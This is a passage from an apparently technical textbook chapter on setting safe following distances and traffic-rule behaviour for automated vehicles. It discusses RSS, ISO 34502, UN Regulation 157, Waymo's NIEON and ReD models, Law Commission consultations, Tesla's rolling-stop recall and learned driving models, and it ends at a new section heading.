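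The 48 m distance also assumes that the follower brakes at 6 m/s². Hasuo defines this value as the hardest braking she can do comfortably, but 6 m/s² is close to an emergency stop, so the values that make RSS agree with German custom leave little braking in reserve. At 4 m/s², which Intel's *Parameter Discussion* gives as a rule of thumb from German driving schools, the same driver would need 88 m.

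Intel published its values as a conservative starting point for its RSS software and acknowledges that they may need adjusting, because German drivers usually leave a gap in metres of only half their speed in km/h. It also notes that some modern cars can brake at 12 m/s², and if the car ahead could do so, the 48 m gap would become 64 m. Weast argues that an automated car should assume the worst behaviour that is reasonable and foreseeable rather than the best brakes on any road, because always allowing for a race car ahead would create gaps long enough to worsen traffic.

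Researchers have also tried to shorten the distance that RSS requires. *Efficiency performance and safety evaluation of the responsibility-sensitive safety* (2025) calls RSS overly conservative and tests a modified version on motorway driving recorded in a naturalistic study in Shanghai.

An automated vehicle's reaction time depends on its computers. *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (Dehler, Thakur and Buchholz, 2026) studies a car that can send its route planning to a remote server. The wireless link adds a delay, so a gap that is safe when the car plans for itself may be too short when the server does. The paper's software prepares to switch back to the car's own computer as soon as the gap is too short for the slower reaction. A regulator who approved a vehicle with one reaction time would therefore have to check that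 the vehicle still achieves it after its computing system changes.

### Calibrating RSS on recorded drivers

Parameters can also come from recordings. Huang, Elli and colleagues (2021) fitted RSS to naturalistic driving data from Los Angeles in *RSS Model Calibration and Evaluation for AV Driving Safety*, a study from Arizona State University and Intel. In the presentation *AV Safety Metrics*, Elli presents this kind of calibration as a way for governments to set the level of risk they want.

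The data in Elli's presentation are three hours of drone recordings from two freeway locations, with more than 30,000 vehicles. She divided the car-following into safe events and safety-critical ones, in which a vehicle braked at 4 m/s² or harder. Only 0.15% of cases were critical. The software then looks for the four RSS parameters that bring the formula closest to the gaps that people left:

$$\min_{\rho,\,a_{\max},\,b_{\min},\,b_{\max}}\;\sum_i\sum_t\left|d_i(t)-d_i^{\text{RSS}}(t)\right|$$

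Here d_i(t) is the gap that driver i left at time t, and the other distance is the one RSS requires at the same speeds. Elli fits the parameters once to the safe events and once to the critical ones. The distance fitted to safe events must be at least as long as the gaps in critical events, and the distance fitted to critical events must be no longer than the gaps in safe events.

The fit to safe driving gave a reaction time of 1.92 seconds. Elli replaced it with 0.5 seconds, an assumed value for an automated vehicle. At 100 km/h, this shortens the distance travelled during the reaction time from 53 m to 14 m. This 39 m reduction is more than the average headway in highD's inner lane, which is about 33 m at that speed.

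This replacement is risky because the 1.92 seconds is one of four numbers that together reproduce the recorded gaps, not a measured reaction time, and other combinations may fit almost as well. For example, a reaction time of 1.3 seconds, an acceleration of 2 m/s² and braking of 8 m/s² for both cars give 47 m at 100 km/h, close to the 48 m above. At 50 km/h this set gives 25 m and the original set gives 21 m, a small difference compared with the variation between drivers. But changing the reaction time to 0.5 seconds in both sets reduces the required gap at 100 km/h to 18 m with the new set and 43 m with the original. Before making the replacement, a team should measure braking and acceleration separately, for instance on a test track.

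### The problem of circularity

A limit fitted to drivers' usual gaps is a poor test of whether those gaps are safe. If every driver in Los Angeles moved 10 m closer to the car ahead, the fitted limit would shrink by about 10 m too. The share of drivers counted as unsafe would hardly change, although sudden stops would cause more crashes.

The objective also affects how many drivers fail to keep the fitted distance. Minimising absolute differences places that distance near the median gap, so about half of the driving that Elli labelled safe would fall short of it, unless the comparison with critical events moves it up or down.

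Huang and colleagues reply that they check safe and critical data against each other, without needing large numbers of crashes. The critical events add information that typical gaps lack. For instance, if people often had to brake hard from gaps of 20 m, the distance fitted to safe driving would have to be longer than 20 m. But this is a weak safeguard, because a driver who tailgates for an hour without braking hard counts as safe. Hard braking also has causes other than a short gap, such as a driver looking up late.

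Recordings of human driving also have a practical use. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want RSS to match how people interpret the duty of care and to avoid overly defensive driving, which would confuse other drivers and block traffic. Recordings can show whether a proposed distance would cause such problems. Checking whether that distance is safe requires evidence that doesn't depend on the gaps drivers usually leave, such as brake tests, measured reaction times and crash records.

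### Slopes, ice and worn brakes

Koopman and colleagues raise a different objection, that no single set of worst-case values works on every road. Braking depends on friction and slope. On a descent at angle θ with friction coefficient μ, the hardest possible braking is about

$$b=g\,(\mu\cos\theta-\sin\theta)$$

where g is 9.8 m/s². On a flat road with a friction coefficient of 0.8, a car can brake at 7.8 m/s² and stop from 50 km/h in 12 m. On flat ice with a coefficient of 0.1, it needs 98 m. On a 10% descent with the same ice, gravity cancels the brakes completely, and no following distance is long enough if the car ahead stops.

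If a developer assumed that the following car was braking on flat ice and the leading car on dry road, the following car would need a gap of about 95 m at 50 km/h, even if it reacted in 0.6 seconds and did not accelerate before braking. On a dry street, other drivers would keep moving into that gap. If the developer assumed dry road everywhere, the safety proof would not apply on ice.

Vehicles vary as well. The car ahead may have better tyres or brakes than the developer assumed, while the automated car may have worn tyres, overheated brakes or brakes wet from a puddle. Turning uses some of the tyres' grip, which leaves less for braking. Conditions can also change while the car is braking, for example when it reaches an icy bridge.

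Koopman and colleagues propose dividing a vehicle's operating conditions into many small regions, which they call micro-operational design domains. Each region has its own limits on friction, slope and braking, so developers can prove that a given following distance is safe within it. One region might cover dry, nearly flat motorways and another icy hills. The vehicle detects which region it is in and keeps the corresponding distance.

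This lets the vehicle keep shorter gaps in good conditions, but the vehicle may still choose the wrong region, for instance by mistaking ice for a wet road. Koopman and colleagues confine the uncertainty to this choice so that the proof within each region remains valid. Their solution therefore depends on how well the vehicle can recognise poor grip before it needs to brake.

*SafeCast* (2025), which describes software for predicting the movements of other road users, instead estimates their acceleration and braking limits from their recent trajectories. These limits adapt to the surroundings without a list of regions. However, most drivers rarely brake hard, so a few seconds of gentle driving is weak evidence of how hard the car ahead could brake.

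### IEEE 2846 and assumptions about other people

Even in perfect conditions, a vehicle has to make assumptions about what other people might do. IEEE 2846-2022, a standard from the engineering association IEEE, specifies which assumptions developers must make explicit. For common situations, it lists the behaviours they need to set limits for. If another vehicle is ahead, developers have to assume how hard it might brake, and if one is alongside, how quickly it might move sideways. Where something blocks the view, they have to assume that a road user could be behind it and how fast that person might appear.

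The standard requires these limits to be reasonably foreseeable but doesn't fix their values. One developer could therefore assume that the car ahead can brake at 8 m/s², another could assume 12 m/s², and both could comply. In the earlier example, these assumptions give following distances of 48 m and 64 m. The standard also doesn't require RSS, although Hasuo writes that supporters of RSS promoted it during the work on IEEE 2846.

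Recordings can help justify a limit on assumed braking, but typical braking is the wrong basis for it. Most drivers in highD brake gently, but the limit has to cover the hardest braking a vehicle should be ready for. As with threshold fitting, someone still has to decide how rare a behaviour must be before a vehicle may ignore it.

### Skilled drivers in ISO 34502 and UN Regulation 157

RSS determines whether a vehicle left enough room before anything went wrong. Two other standards focus on whether the vehicle could have avoided the crash after the danger arose. They build on a United Nations goal that automated vehicles should cause no injuries or deaths that are "reasonably foreseeable and preventable".

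ISO 34502, an international standard based on work by Japanese carmakers, systematically lists foreseeable situations. For motorways, it defines 24 traffic scenarios by combining three types of road section (main road, merge and exit), two actions by the automated vehicle (keeping or changing lane) and four actions by another vehicle (cutting in, leaving the lane, accelerating and decelerating). It also covers conditions that affect sensors, such as reflected light, or vehicle control, such as strong wind.

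*Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* tested the main-road scenarios on highD and found some definitions too narrow. Read strictly, "deceleration" requires the vehicle ahead to be slower than the one behind, so the category misses cases where the vehicle ahead is faster but starts to brake. With wider definitions, the formulas matched more than 96% of the traces in which danger arose between two cars.

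ISO 34502 and UN Regulation 157 use a model of a competent and careful human driver to decide which collisions are preventable. The regulation, which covers automated lane keeping on motorways and similar roads, models a driver who takes 0.4 seconds to judge that there is a risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. Braking then takes 0.6 seconds to reach its full strength of 0.774 g (7.6 m/s²). If this driver could avoid a collision in a simulated scenario, the automated vehicle should avoid it too.

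For example, suppose an automated car is travelling at 100 km/h when another car cuts in at 80 km/h. The modelled driver would close in by 6.4 m before braking, by 2.9 m while her braking builds up and by 0.7 m after that. If the gap is more than 10 m when she first notices the cut-in, she avoids the collision. If it is 7 m, she doesn't, and the model classifies the collision as unpreventable.

With the half-speedometer values, RSS would require a gap of 66 m in the same situation, because it also allows for the other car braking hard after cutting in. A cut-in at 15 m is therefore dangerous under RSS, but a collision would be preventable under Regulation 157. Under RSS, the cut-in would be reckless and the other driver would be at fault, although the automated car would still have to respond.

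The competent driver model in Regulation 157 is simple enough to calculate by hand, but it covers only braking. Real drivers also steer, hesitate and change their minds. These behaviours matter at junctions and when an oncoming car crosses into their lane.

### Waymo's reference drivers

Waymo has developed more detailed models of a good driver to test its own cars. In 2022 it introduced NIEON (non-impaired, with eyes always on the conflict). Waymo (2022) uses this model as a benchmark for how well its software avoids crashes and reduces injuries in urgent situations. Waymo acknowledges that no real driver is always this attentive, so NIEON sets a higher standard than average driving.

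In *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (2026), Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues tested Waymo's software and NIEON, a model of an attentive human driver, in simulations of reconstructed fatal collisions. In the 16 conflicts that arose, Waymo's software reduced the risk of serious injury by 93% and NIEON by 84%. The software did better than NIEON in every conflict. The sample is small and Waymo was evaluating its own product, but an attentive human driver is a demanding benchmark.

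NIEON starts each conflict at the tested vehicle's speed and position, so if Waymo's car had been following too closely, NIEON would have been too. The comparison therefore measures emergency reactions and can't show whether the car drove sensibly beforehand. A team would need RSS or another standard to check following distance.

In June 2026, Waymo (2026) announced a newer model called ReD, short for Reference Driver. NIEON mainly models when a person would react, whereas ReD also chooses between braking, steering and a combination of both, and can change its plan as the situation develops. Schumann, Engström and colleagues (2025), from Delft University of Technology and Waymo, describe how it works in *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers*:

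1. The model estimates another car's distance and speed from how large it appears and how quickly its image grows. It can't detect very slow growth, so it notices braking later when the car is far away.
2. It predicts many possible paths for the other car and considers lawful ones more likely, such as staying in lane or yielding. If the car starts to break a rule, the model relaxes this expectation.
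3. It keeps a running total of how badly its current plan fits the predicted future. When this total, which the researchers call surprise, reaches a threshold, the model looks for a new plan.
4. It compares a limited number of plans and picks the best it can find, weighing the risk of a crash against lost speed, harsh control and leaving the lane. Moving a foot from one pedal to the other takes 0.2 seconds.

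In one simulation, the model followed another car at 15 m/s with a gap of 1.5 seconds (22.5 m). After the other car began to brake, the model took 1.4 seconds to react: 0.6 to detect the braking, 0.6 to form a new plan and 0.2 to move its foot. It still avoided a crash by braking. With this reaction time and the earlier acceleration and braking values, RSS would require a gap of 52 m. Most of the difference comes from the worst-case assumption that the follower accelerates while reacting. Without it, RSS would require only 26 m.

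Schumann and colleagues fitted the parameters by hand, using earlier research on braking and a driving-simulator study in Leeds in which an oncoming car crossed into the participant's lane. They then tested the model with the same parameters on a Canadian simulator study in which a car turned right into the participant's path without yielding. The model's median reaction times were mostly within 0.2 seconds of the participants'. This match is better evidence for the model than a good fit to the Leeds data, although the test involved only 26 people in each of two versions of the situation.

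The model also reproduced human failures. In one version of the Leeds study, the oncoming car headed for the participant at a shallow angle. Most participants crashed, and the model crashed in 82% of simulations. When the researchers let it compare ten times as many plans, it crashed in 52%. At the Canadian junction, the model avoided nearly every crash when they removed its expectation that other drivers follow the rules.

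The expectation that other drivers will follow the rules is an implicit rule that people need to drive normally. Without it, the model became unrealistically cautious in ordinary traffic, because any car in the next lane might swerve. But the same expectation makes people react too late when someone breaks the rules.

These results make ReD a convincing model of how attentive people behave, but they don't show that it is careful and competent enough to serve as a safety standard. Waymo describes it as careful and competent, yet its parameters come partly from ordinary simulator participants, most of whom crashed in the hardest situation. If a regulator treated every collision that ReD couldn't avoid as unpreventable, an automated vehicle with the same weaknesses could pass, even though faster computers could compare more plans.

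The tests also involved only one other vehicle at a time, which never reacted to the model. The researchers programmed the traffic norms separately for each situation. Waymo has released the research code under a non-commercial licence, so outside researchers can test the model in busier traffic and vary how many plans the modelled driver considers.

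## Deciding which human habits a vehicle should follow

Most drivers in Omaha rolled through stop signs when nobody was coming, and the average driver in highD's inner lane followed more closely than German practice allows. A habit may be common because it helps traffic, because police rarely punish it, or because drivers misjudge the danger, so its frequency alone doesn't settle whether a vehicle should copy it. Moving over for merging traffic is easy to accept because it is legal and has little downside, so a vehicle can do it whenever the next lane is clear. Habits that break a written rule are harder to decide on.

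In 2018, the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, which advise on law reform, asked the public whether an automated vehicle should ever be allowed to exceed the speed limit, mount the pavement, or edge through pedestrians who are blocking its way. Human drivers sometimes do each of these. British police guidelines recommend a fixed penalty only when a driver exceeds the limit by at least 10% plus 2 mph, so a driver doing 34 mph in a 30 mph zone usually goes unpunished. Two statutes in England and Wales make driving on the pavement an offence, and only one of them makes an exception for saving a life.

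### Strict legality

The case for obeying every traffic law starts from the fact that police tolerate slight speeding but the law does not permit it. The Scottish Law Commission's analysis of consultation responses quotes the Parliamentary Advisory Council for Transport Safety (PACTS), which attributes the police margin to the limited accuracy of enforcement equipment and a policy of pursuing serious offenders. Phil Goodwin, a professor who also responded, adds that the margin allowed for old speedometers and brief inattention, neither of which excuses software. Unlike a person who drifts up to 34 mph by a small mistake, a company that programs a car to drive at that speed has decided in advance to break the law on every trip. PACTS finds it hard to see how that company could escape liability for a crash.

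Transport Systems Catapult, a British research centre, warned that any tolerance for speeding would become the new limit, because manufacturers compete to make their cars attractive to buyers.

Even those who want automated vehicles to obey traffic law consider this only a minimum. Norbury's *Response to the Law Commissions ‘joint preliminary consultation paper’ on Automated Vehicles* sets out PACTS's principles, which require vehicles to comply with traffic law and also to make pedestrians and cyclists feel safe. The second requirement rules out passing them closely or at speed.

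### Fitting in with other drivers

The opposing argument is that people drive by shared expectations, and a vehicle that ignores them causes trouble. In their 2022 review, Wang and colleagues describe a driver stuck behind a car waiting to turn left. She passes it on the right by crossing a solid white line, which is slightly illegal but keeps traffic moving. Transport Canada made a similar point about speed in its response to the British consultation, where it considered 5 to 10 km/h above the limit arguably reasonable in mixed traffic because differences in speed contribute to crashes.

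The insurer Zurich pointed to the A9 in Scotland, where safety improved after the limit for lorries rose from 40 to 50 mph. This is weak support for tolerated speeding because the lorries were obeying a new limit, and average-speed cameras began operating there at the same time.

Crash records of early automated cars seemed to offer more direct evidence. The Center for Connected and Automated Transportation's *Construction of “Driving Etiquette” database* (2017) describes a project in Ann Arbor, Michigan, prompted by the crash record of Google's cars. They had been in 15 crashes in 1.4 million miles, about four times the reported human rate. The researchers suspected that the cars drove too unusually for the people around them. The true difference was probably smaller, because many minor crashes between human drivers go unreported.

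Peng and Huang (2019), in *Driving Etiquette*, the project's final report, add that other vehicles hit Waymo's cars 13 times across 2015 and 2016 but only 3 times in 2017, and attribute the drop to a change in how the cars drove. The 2017 rate was 8.5 crashes per million miles. The report doesn't give the mileage for 2015, so the earlier rate is unknown. It would be 20 per million if all 13 crashes had happened in 2016. Chance could also explain much of the difference, because there were only 3 crashes in 2017.

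### Breaking a rule to avoid harm

A narrower position allows a vehicle to break a traffic rule only when doing so lowers the risk. The RAC Foundation, a British motoring research charity, argued that the public already accepts a hierarchy of rules, in which a driver may swerve onto an empty pavement to avoid a child. *Automated Vehicles and Roadmanship* (2022), from Mcity, a research centre at the University of Michigan, quotes a similar idea from the RAND Corporation, which defines roadmanship as driving safely, causing no danger to others, and reacting well to danger that other people cause, "regardless of legality". That definition covers emergencies that someone else caused, so it does not support everyday speeding.

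Even in emergencies, breaking the speed limit often helps less than people expect. The infrastructure company Amey described a car overtaking a lorry on a two-lane motorway when a broken-down lorry appears ahead in the overtaking lane. Suppose the car is doing 70 mph, the moving lorry is doing 56 mph, and the car must gain another 30 m before it can move in. At 70 mph, the car needs 150 m of road to gain that distance. If it accelerates at 2 m/s² to 79 mph, it needs 113 m. If it brakes at 6 m/s², it stops in 82 m, and it could fall back behind the moving lorry before then. Speeding therefore avoids a crash only at distances where braking would too, unless the car takes more than about a second to react.

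Mounting the pavement has a similar problem. Transport Systems Catapult expected that swerving would almost never be the best option on 30 mph roads. People may step out of buildings where the car's sensors can't see them, and hitting the kerb may make the car hard to control.

Edging through pedestrians is the most difficult case, because the danger comes from the vehicle. Charles Fox, who studies encounters between pedestrians and automated vehicles, used game theory to argue that people will always step in front of a vehicle that is certain to stop, so the vehicle must pose a small but credible threat. The threat in his argument can be anything pedestrians dislike, not just injury. The engineering consultancy Apollo Vehicle Safety suggested increasingly strident sounds or a spray of water.

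### What became of the three questions

| An automated vehicle might | Respondents | In favour |
|---|---|---|
| Mount the pavement for an emergency vehicle | 124 | 70 |
| Mount the pavement to avoid a collision | 124 | 64 |
| Mount the pavement to keep traffic flowing | 124 | 46 |
| Exceed the speed limit within police tolerance | 123 | About half |
| Edge through pedestrians | 125 | About 30 |

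Respondents' support was lower when the benefit was convenience instead of safety. The respondents were companies, charities, public bodies and interested individuals, so the counts are not a poll of the public.

The commissions left all three questions open. They concluded that nobody could write a digital highway code with a precise rule for every situation. They suggested a forum where developers and regulators would discuss how to interpret vague rules and when a vehicle may cross a white line or mount the pavement. In their joint report, the Law Commission of England and Wales and Scottish Law Commission (2022) recommended new laws for automated vehicles, and Parliament passed the Automated Vehicles Act in 2024. The Act leaves the standard of driving to a statement of safety principles, which the government has so far only drafted.

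### Whether lawful gaps invite others to cut in

One objection to strict legality is that other drivers will fill a lawful gap, leaving the vehicle in more danger than if it had followed closely. Althoff and Lösch, at the Technical University of Munich, examined this in *Can Automated Road Vehicles Harmonize with Traffic Flow*, using NGSIM recordings of 2,442 vehicles on a Los Angeles boulevard and 6,101 on US 101. They treated each recorded car as if it were automated, keeping the human driver's gap but reducing the reaction time from 2 seconds to 0.3. They calculated safe gaps with the stopping-distance formula described earlier, assuming both cars can brake at 8 m/s².

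| Share of gaps that were too short | Human, 2 s | Automated, 0.3 s |
|---|---|---|
| Following on the boulevard | 52% | 3% |
| Following on US 101 | 61% | 1% |
| Just after a cut-in on the boulevard | 48% | 11% |
| Just after a cut-in on US 101 | 79% | 14% |

Althoff and Lösch conclude that automated vehicles can follow about as closely as people do and still be safe, so they don't need to leave gaps large enough to attract other drivers. The safe gap depends on braking as well as reaction time. At a steady 15 m/s, the automated car needs a gap of only 4.5 m, but it needs 9.2 m if it can brake at only 6 m/s² and the car ahead brakes at 8 m/s². NGSIM's position errors, which can exceed 1 m, also matter a great deal at such short distances.

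The larger problem is that a 0.3-second gap, though safe, is not lawful. A vehicle that had to follow Britain's two-second rule would need the gap in the human column, which most drivers on both roads failed to keep. The study did not observe how other drivers would respond to a vehicle that left more room. Short gaps don't prevent all cut-ins, though. On US 101, 29% of cut-ins were into gaps already too short under the two-second rule. A team could test whether longer gaps invite more cut-ins by counting cut-ins per hour of following at each gap length.

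Even frequent cut-ins would delay an automated vehicle only slightly. If a car moves in 1.2 seconds behind the old leader, and the automated vehicle drops back to two seconds behind the new one, it loses 1.2 seconds. Twenty such cut-ins in one trip would delay it by 24 seconds. The danger just after each cut-in matters more, and the vehicle can reduce it by easing off as soon as the other car starts to move over.

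### Tesla's rolling stops

Tesla programmed a tolerated traffic violation, the rolling stop, into its software. According to US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) recall 22V-037, a test version of Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" software let cars pass all-way stop signs at up to 5.6 mph without stopping. The feature worked only if the driver had enabled it and the software detected good visibility, speed limits of 30 mph or less on every road at the junction, and no moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby. The Omaha drivers rolled through stop signs in much the same conditions.

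Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries caused by its rolling-stop feature, but after meetings with NHTSA in January 2022, it recalled 53,822 cars and disabled the feature through a software update. A developer in the United States therefore can't assume that breaking a traffic rule is acceptable because most people do it and nobody has been hurt.

In October 2025, NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of about 2.9 million Teslas after reports that cars using Full Self-Driving had run red lights or driven into lanes for oncoming traffic. The agency initially counted 58 incidents. That December, it raised the count to about 80 in a letter requesting information from Tesla. It had not decided whether the software was defective.

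A car that runs a red light may have learned to do so from human drivers, or it may have misread the signal. Removing examples of drivers running red lights from the training data would help only in the first case.

### Learning only from safe drivers

A developer could avoid bad habits by excluding drivers who have them from the data. The Ann Arbor project aimed to make automated vehicles drive "like safe human drivers", and its data came from a programme with 2,800 equipped vehicles. But Peng and Huang's report describes no test for which drivers count as safe. They fitted their curves to data from all the drivers, including 161,009 stretches of following and 422,249 cut-ins.

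Crash records would hardly have helped to decide which drivers to exclude. The speed data cover 3.7 million km by 2,468 drivers, or about 1,500 km each. If Google's early crash rate really was four times the human one, people crash about once every 600,000 km. The whole dataset would then contain about six crashes, and excluding everyone who crashed would remove less than 1% of the drivers.

Selecting drivers by how they drive is more practical but can be circular. The average highway headway in the project was 1.42 seconds. If a team excluded the quarter of drivers with the shortest headways, the average would rise to about 1.53 seconds, but only because the team had decided that short headways were unsafe. A better method is to select drivers by a different habit, such as how often they brake hard, and then measure the headways of those who remain. That requires recordings of each driver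 over weeks, which drones can't provide.

### Ranking the rules

Another approach is to let the vehicle learn from all the recorded drivers but rank what it learned below safety and the law. The planner first discards any movement that risks a collision, then any that breaks a traffic law, and uses the learned preferences to choose among the rest. A learned headway can then make the vehicle leave more room than the law requires, but never less.

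A vehicle that strictly ranks every traffic law above progress can get stuck. If an illegally parked van blocks its lane beside double white lines, the vehicle will wait until the van leaves, because crossing the lines is illegal even when the road is empty. Singapore's 2019 technical reference for automated vehicles discusses this situation and ranks road rules by importance, with safety as the main objective and traffic flow second.

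*The Reasonable Crowd* (Helou, Dusi and colleagues, 2021) tested a ranked list of 14 rules, called a rulebook. The software compares two ways of driving through a scene by the most important rule each one breaks. It chooses the one whose broken rule ranks lower or, if both break the same rule, the one that breaks it less. The top rule is to avoid hitting pedestrians and cyclists, followed by avoiding other vehicles. The speed limit is near the bottom, below keeping clear of parked cars, so ranking rules does not by itself put the law first.

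Such a list becomes harder to write as it grows. Fourteen rules form 91 pairs, and in each pair the experts may rank either rule higher or leave the two unranked. This allows up to 3⁹¹ possible rulebooks, a number with 44 digits.

### Asking people to judge manoeuvres

Helou and colleagues also asked people which driving they considered more reasonable, which gives evidence about expectations that recordings of traffic lack. They created 92 simulated scenes with 576 ways of driving through them. Sixty-five experienced North American drivers watched pairs of videos and chose the more reasonable driving, making 40,560 choices in total. The researchers used these choices to determine the preferred video in each of 1,682 pairs, then tested how often the rulebook and several learned models agreed with these preferences. The learned models were given only scores for how badly the driving in each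 video broke the 14 rules.

| Judge | Agreement with the combined choice |
|---|---|
| Median human participant | 84.1% |
| Random forest | 82.3% |
| Logistic regression | 79.1% |
| Rulebook, with a small decision tree for unranked pairs | 78.4% |
| Decision tree alone | 76.4% |

The experts wrote the rulebook without seeing the data, yet it did about as well as the easily interpretable learned models. The margins of error are 2 to 4 percentage points, so the order of the last three rows could be due to chance.

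The averages don't show an important failure. In one pair, the car hits either a pedestrian or another vehicle. Of 34 participants, 29 preferred the collision with the vehicle, and the rulebook gave the same result. The random forest and the logistic regression both selected the collision with the pedestrian. About 14% of the pairs contained a collision, but the models were trained to match as many choices as possible, so a wrong choice about a pedestrian counted no more than one about lane position.

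In another pair, the car either passes far too close to a vehicle on its right or drifts slightly onto the wrong side of the road. All 14 participants preferred the slight drift, but the rulebook wrongly rejects any drift because it ranks staying on the correct side of the road above leaving enough space. Helou and colleagues suggest ignoring breaches below a threshold learned from data. A team could do this for road position while keeping the rule against collisions absolute.

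Preference data have limits too. Participants watched videos, in which speed and comfort are hard to judge, and some videos didn't clearly show whether a collision had happened. The other road users never reacted to the car. In about a fifth of the pairs, the majority was 70% or less, so it was unclear what people expect.

### Training a driving model on the Highway Code

Developers can also train a model on written rules after it has learned from examples. In *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine-Tuning Vision–Language–Action Models with Symbolic Traffic Rules*, Dagda, Asodia and colleagues (2026) did this with a model that turns a camera image and a text description into steering and throttle commands. The model first learned to imitate about 20,000 examples from a driving simulator. The "expert" in these examples was a simple automatic driver, so the study doesn't show whether the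 method can correct human habits.

The researchers then wrote software checks for three parts of the Highway Code: safe speed, following distance, and giving way to pedestrians and cyclists. In each scene the model tried four slightly different actions. The software predicted where each would take the car and gave it a reward:

$$R=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{r}s_r+0.05\,\frac{n_{\text{pass}}}{n}-\lVert a-a^*\rVert^2$$

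Here n is the number of rules that apply, s_r is +1 if the action obeys rule r and −1 if it doesn't, and n_pass is the number of rules obeyed. The last term penalises differences between the action a and the expert's action a*.

This reward weighs obeying rules against imitating the expert instead of ranking one above the other. If one rule applies, obeying it earns 2.05 points, while changing the throttle from full to zero loses only 1. If three rules apply, each is worth 0.68 points, so copying the expert can earn more than obeying one of them.

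The share of checks passed rose from 92.9% to 97.6%. Of the three rules, compliance improved most on yielding. After imitation alone, the model never slowed for pedestrians when the rule required it, and after the extra training it always did. Compliance with the following-distance rule hardly improved, rising from about 87% to 90% of the cases where it applied. Dagda and colleagues attribute this to the required distance, which keeps changing with the car ahead and the road conditions.

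The model was trained and tested on the same checks, so the pass rate measures how well it learned those checks, including any mistakes in them. The test also used recorded scenes, in which the model's driving did not affect what happened next. The model received no reward for reaching the destination. The best version braked in 38.7% of straight driving, compared with about 30% for two other versions trained on the same rules, so a developer would need to check that it had not become too cautious for real traffic.

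### Matching traffic at 10 km/h over the limit

Suppose a motorway has a limit of 100 km/h, and free-flowing cars travel at 110. Should an automated vehicle match them?

A vehicle that copies drivers who exceed the speed limit by 10 km/h (6.2 mph) would be breaking the law, and whether police would tolerate this depends on the road. In Britain, the police margin on a 70 mph road is 9 mph, so the driver would probably avoid a penalty. On a 30 mph road the margin is 5 mph, and the driver could be fined. A developer who accepts strict legality can reject the habit because it is illegal. Any other developer has to show that the extra speed makes the vehicle safer.

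Stopping distance is a reason not to copy human drivers who go faster. With a reaction time of 1 second and braking of 6 m/s², the vehicle needs 92 m to stop from 100 km/h and 108 m from 110 km/h. If an obstacle appears 92 m ahead, a vehicle travelling at 100 km/h just stops in time, while one travelling at 110 km/h hits it at 50 km/h.

Matching the speed of traffic reduces overtaking. On a road carrying 1,000 cars an hour at 110 km/h, about 90 would overtake a vehicle that drove at 100 km/h for an hour. But the evidence that driving slightly slower than others causes crashes is weak, as the history of the Solomon curve showed. Lorries already travel more slowly in the inside lane, so a car doing 100 km/h there would surprise few people.

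Many drivers would nevertheless accept the extra speed. In a 2019 poll of 2,201 members of its opinion panel, the RAC, a British motoring organisation, found that 68% supported letting automated vehicles exceed the limit within police tolerance to maintain traffic flow. Peng and Huang also found highway speeds well above the limit in recordings of traffic, especially where the limit was low. But neither drivers' support for letting automated vehicles speed nor their own speeding shows that they rely on every car to speed, and those who want to go faster can overtake.

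Finally, the choice depends on how easily the developer could undo a mistake. Choosing 100 km/h adds five and a half minutes to a 100 km trip, and the developer can raise the speed later. Choosing 110 can also be reversed in software, as Tesla's update was, but that would not undo any injuries the higher speed had caused. A large fleet driving at 110 could also raise the average speed of traffic and encourage other drivers to go faster, and an update to the fleet would not slow those drivers down again.

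The vehicle should therefore drive at 100 km/h, keep to the inside lane when it isn't overtaking, and use the recorded speeds to predict how quickly cars will approach from behind. If the slower speed causes crashes on a particular road, the developer should take the evidence to the authority that sets the limit. A higher limit would apply to everyone, and the vehicle could then legally drive faster.

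## Testing learned rules in new places and rare situations

A rule learned on one road may fail in other places or in rare situations, and more data from the same road does not solve either problem. For example, a merging rule that suits the motorways around Cologne may be wrong in Shanghai or Los Angeles. It may also be useless at a police roadblock, because recordings of ordinary traffic hardly ever contain one.

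The comparisons of roundabout courtesy and of violation rates at merges suggested differences between countries, but neither could show whether those differences came from the drivers or the roads.

### Moving a driving model between countries

Lu, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-cultural Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles Using Data-light Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, tried to adapt a driving model to a new country with very little local data. They used highD for Germany, NGSIM for the United States and a third highway dataset for China. Their method splits driving into a part that all drivers are assumed to share and a part that belongs to one place:

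$$Q(s,a)=\Psi(s,a)^{\top}w$$

Q scores how good an acceleration a is in a traffic situation s, counting its later consequences. Ψ is a neural network that turns the situation and the action into 12 numbers, and w is a list of 12 weights that stands for the local driving culture. The method has three steps:

1. Set all 12 weights to 1 and train Ψ on the full German data, so that the model reproduces the accelerations people chose.
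2. Freeze Ψ.
3. Adjust only the 12 weights, using a small sample from the new country.

Fitting twelve numbers takes far fewer examples than training a whole network. The samples were 1.33% of the Chinese data and 2.2% of the American data. If those shares refer to distance, they amount to about 87 km and 111 km of driving.

Lu and colleagues compared the adapted model with the unchanged German one and with a standard network trained only on local data. The table gives the error in time to collision.

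| Model | Local data used | Error, China | Error, United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| German model, adapted | 1.33% / 2.2% | 1.8 s | 0.42 s |
| German model, unchanged | None | 5.5 s | 5.3 s |
| Local network | 80% | 2.4 s | 3.4 s |
| Local network | 30% | 8.0 s | 11.4 s |

The adapted model also changed lanes about as often as people did, in 32% of Chinese and 29% of American trajectories. A local network trained on 5% of the data changed lanes in more than half.

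These results look better than they are. The local network was trained from scratch, so its poor scores partly reflect the lack of earlier training on German data. A fairer comparison would use the same network, trained on highD and then adjusted with the same small sample. The unchanged German model also did well on some measures. It reproduced the average speeds of calm, moderate and aggressive Chinese drivers to within 0.3 m/s, and its error for American accelerations was slightly lower than the adapted model's (0.40 against 0.46 m/s²).

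The measure of time to collision is unusual too. It averages over vehicles in eight directions and ignores whether they are approaching or moving away. Some of the other figures are probably wrong, because the paper gives identical error values for speed and acceleration, which have different units.

The biggest problem is that the three datasets differ in congestion as well as country. Most German speeds were between 15 and 45 m/s, while Chinese and American speeds were between 0 and 25 m/s. The 12 weights may therefore reflect the difference between flowing and crowded traffic. A team could check this by adapting the model from fast German traffic to German traffic jams. If the weights change as much as they did for China, they are a poor measure of culture.

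### Scoring a rule at an unseen site

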